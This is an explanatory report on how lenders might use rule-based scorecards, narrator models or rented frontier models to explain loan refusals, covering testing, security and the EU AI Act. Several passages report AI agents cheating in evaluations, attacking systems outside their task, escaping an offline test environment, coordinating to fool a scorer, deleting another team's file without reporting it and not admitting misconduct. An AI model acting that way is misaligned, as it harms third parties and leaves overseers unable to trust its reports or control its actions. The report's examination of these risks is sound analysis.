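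Renting the model also discloses each applicant's documents to the supplier, even when nothing goes wrong. A contract can restrict what the supplier does with them. A narrator that runs on the lender's own computers avoids this disclosure.

The supplier of a rented model can also update it without the lender requesting or noticing the change, and the model may then behave differently. A scorecard or a downloaded narrator changes only when the lender changes it. Suppose a refusal letter in June tells an applicant that she would qualify if she cut her card balances to 50% of her limits. She does so by September, but the supplier has since updated the model, and it refuses her again.

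New versions appear quickly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists five releases by Google and OpenAI between 10 and 18 November 2026. The companies announced these releases rather than updating models silently, but the tests suggest how much can change from one version to the next. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of agent runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

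That change was for the better, but updates can also make things worse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute ran these tests in simulation with the model's cyber safeguards off. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that training on a small share of contaminated data triggered dishonesty in unrelated areas. A supplier might therefore adjust a model for another customer and unintentionally make the model's loan letters less honest.

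A lender can ask for a fixed, dated version of a model and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. The lender then knows in advance when the model will change, but must still test everything again after each change.

### Abilities the task never needs

The most capable models can bring security risks, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also demonstrate how to exploit such flaws, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos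 Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

Customers can't order a frontier model with only the abilities they need. Willison, for example, describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, not a specialised hacking tool. The same model could have read payslips, although no lender could have obtained it for that purpose.

Other companies' models soon had comparable skills. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy, which had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted weaknesses. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (counts from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Public customers get these models with safeguards on, and these mostly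 hold. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons got past the safeguards 2.9% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

The lender's decision doesn't necessarily make the world much more dangerous. Someone who wants to misuse GPT-6.2 Astra can open an account with OpenAI, and has little reason to go through a loan application instead. If the lender's system accepts only loan files and returns only decisions and letters, outsiders may also find it hard to use the model's other abilities through it.

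A general model's abilities matter more when it has access to the lender's internal systems. An attacker who takes control of a narrator can make it write a bad letter, but one who takes control of a frontier agent can use its hacking skills from inside those systems. The potential damage depends on the agent's permissions, so the lender should let it read only the current applicant's file and require a person to approve each message.

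### Testing each system

A scorecard is easy to test because it adds up points that are set separately for each input. If it has twelve inputs with five bands each, there are $5^{12}$ possible combinations, or about 244 million, but a tester needs to check only $12 \times 5 = 60$ numbers. Adding a narrator doesn't change those numbers. The lender then also has to check the narrator's letters, but software can compare each one with the scorecard.

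A frontier model accepts documents of any wording and layout, so testers can only sample. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each run, it will pass $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, the lender needs enough clean runs to push this below 5%, or roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The lender would need to repeat these runs after each update, and they would cover only the kinds of document the lender had thought to include.

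Agents can also spoil a test by cheating. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

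The American standards agency NIST has also found agents solving test tasks with information they were not supposed to have. The same could happen if a lender tested an agent with web access on a well-known public set of old loans. Because the outcomes are online, the agent could look up who defaulted, and its excellent results would not show how well it assesses new applicants.

### Capability and misconduct

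Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, gives little evidence that more capable models misbehave more. Its cheating test puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
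|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's toughest network every time, cheated least, while the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most. The uncertainty ranges are wide (Faisal gives 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but not wide enough to explain a gap this large. AISI likewise found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and thinks training methods have a large influence. A lender that chose a smaller model for safety could therefore end up with one that cheats more.

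A low cheating score also doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. OpenAI's models do well on Gray Swan's test, yet one of them, GPT-6 Astra, carried out more unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors in AISI's simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking benchmark escaped an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

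All of these were agent tasks, in which models could run code, delete files or reach other computers. A narrator that receives three reason codes and returns a paragraph can't do any of that, so a 62.8% cheating rate doesn't tell us how often Gemini 3.8 Flash would write a false letter. The rates are relevant to the frontier model in the loan example because it can take actions.

Capability still affects how much damage misconduct does. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful, even if they don't cheat more often. A lender therefore needs to know both a model's record of misconduct and what the model could do with the access the lender plans to give it.

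### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, whatever customers use the models for. These companies must document the model, tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of free and open-source models can skip some of the documentation, so a lender that downloads an open-source narrator may receive less information about it.

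Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the most advanced models if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

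A common rule of thumb shows which models these thresholds catch. Training takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. With 10 trillion tokens, a narrator of half a billion parameters needs about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, below the $10^{23}$ that indicates a general-purpose model. One of 3 billion parameters needs $1.8 \times 10^{23}$, which is above it. A model would need around 170 billion parameters to reach the threshold for systemic risk. The X-ray classifier would not count as general-purpose at any size, because the Commission excludes models trained for a single task, such as transcribing speech (PYMNTS).

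The lender doesn't take on the model developer's duties by using the model, or usually by training it further. It would become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if this further training took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training the 3-billion-parameter narrator on 50,000 letters of 500 tokens each takes about $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The limit for that model would be $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, more than 100,000 times as many.

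A lender that uses a general-purpose model can take on different legal duties. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it can be different companies, each with its own obligations. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, if the lender uses a general-purpose assistant that wasn't classified as high-risk to assess creditworthiness, it changes the assistant's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If it buys a finished credit-scoring product instead, the seller is the provider and the lender is only a deployer.

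In the first case, the assistant's original supplier must normally hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the lender access for testing. These duties don't apply if the supplier clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a supplier can shift most of the burden to the lender with one sentence in its terms of use. A narrator that only rewrites reason codes seems less likely to trigger the rule because it doesn't assess anyone, though a regulator could treat it and the scorecard as a single system.

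These rules on providers start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027. They will make it more expensive for a lender to use a general assistant to make credit decisions, and give the lender another reason to keep its scorecard. The duties on model developers don't require anyone to check whether the loan letters a model writes are true.

### Whether explanation rules change what firms buy

Explanation requirements increase demand for powerful models only if they lead firms to buy models they would not otherwise have bought. No published survey, procurement record or supervisor's report appears to show this happening. There is no good evidence of the opposite effect either.

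Many firms are adopting general-purpose models, but they may be doing so to cut costs or improve performance rather than to meet an explainability requirement. A useful study would compare two activities, only one of which is subject to the requirement. Suppose that after a new rule for consumer credit, the share of credit decisions made by general-purpose models rose from 5% to 25%, while their share of fraud checks, which had no such rule, rose from 5% to 23%. If both shares would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the rule would explain about 2 points of the 20-point rise in credit decisions.

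The timing of the rules makes this hard to study for now. American creditors had to give reasons long before language models existed. The AI Act's main duties for credit scoring have not started, and by October 2026 standards bodies had published only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Court of Justice's ruling of February 2025 may offer the best opportunity, since researchers could compare the models European lenders used before and after it.

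The evidence from individual cases is mixed, and none of them shows conclusively whether explainability requirements push developers toward more capable systems. When analysts at the Singaporean bank OCBC needed reasons for fraud alerts, the bank kept its narrow model for detecting fraud and added a separate system to explain the alerts. NVIDIA built models that explain their driving, but the reasons it gave publicly were mainly safety, performance and easier testing.

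Even if rules pushed firms to switch, the effect on the most dangerous models would depend on which models they chose. Self-explanations mostly stop improving once models reach between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and firms can download models of that size, so this demand would bring little money to frontier developers. Pressure toward frontier models is more plausible for tasks that require accurate descriptions of images, where the strongest models have a clear advantage.

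### McCluskey's opposite prediction

Peter McCluskey expected explanation requirements to discourage riskier AI systems, because he thought testing by experiment would cost more for systems that use concepts foreign to people. He also considers such systems harder to align with human wishes.

The cost of testing a language model by experiment gives this some support, since the scorecard needs no such test. If a frontier model reads documents containing 40 facts, removing them one at a time takes $41 \times 50 = 2{,}050$ responses for one applicant, compared with 550 for ten facts. Testing every pair of the 40 facts would add 39,000 responses. At one cent per response, the basic test costs \$20.50 and the test of pairs \$390 more. A mortgage lender might accept \$20.50, but a mobile operator selling a €10-a-month contract would not.

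But this extra work comes from the number of facts and the randomness of the answers, and it would be the same for two models that read the same file, however foreign the concepts inside one of them. Foreign concepts add much work only when nobody knows which features to vary, as with an image. The X-ray classifier is hard to explain because it works from patterns nobody has named, yet it can only label X-rays. A frontier language model is much easier to question in human terms because it learned from human writing, but it can also break into computer networks. A rule that penalised foreign concepts could therefore penalise the classifier more, even though it is the safer of the two.

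McCluskey was mainly comparing advanced general systems with one another, where the argument works better. For example, a developer that had to document how a model's answers depend on earlier conversation would have a reason to reduce that dependence, which would make the model more predictable. He acknowledged that a system asked whether it plans to take over the world might answer no for reasons that have little to do with the question's wording, such as a belief that it would fail. Testers would have to find and alter that belief inside the model, and he worried that developers might falsely claim to have found it. He expected any actual law to be either so broad that it blocked useful software or so full of loopholes that it achieved little.

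Existing explanation laws are a poor test of his idea because they accept simpler explanations than he wanted and mostly apply to the organisation that makes a decision about someone, not to the company that trains the model. Credit law doesn't require a laboratory to explain a system it develops, even if the system uses concepts entirely foreign to people. It requires an explanation only when a lender uses the system to refuse a loan, and the lender has to provide it.
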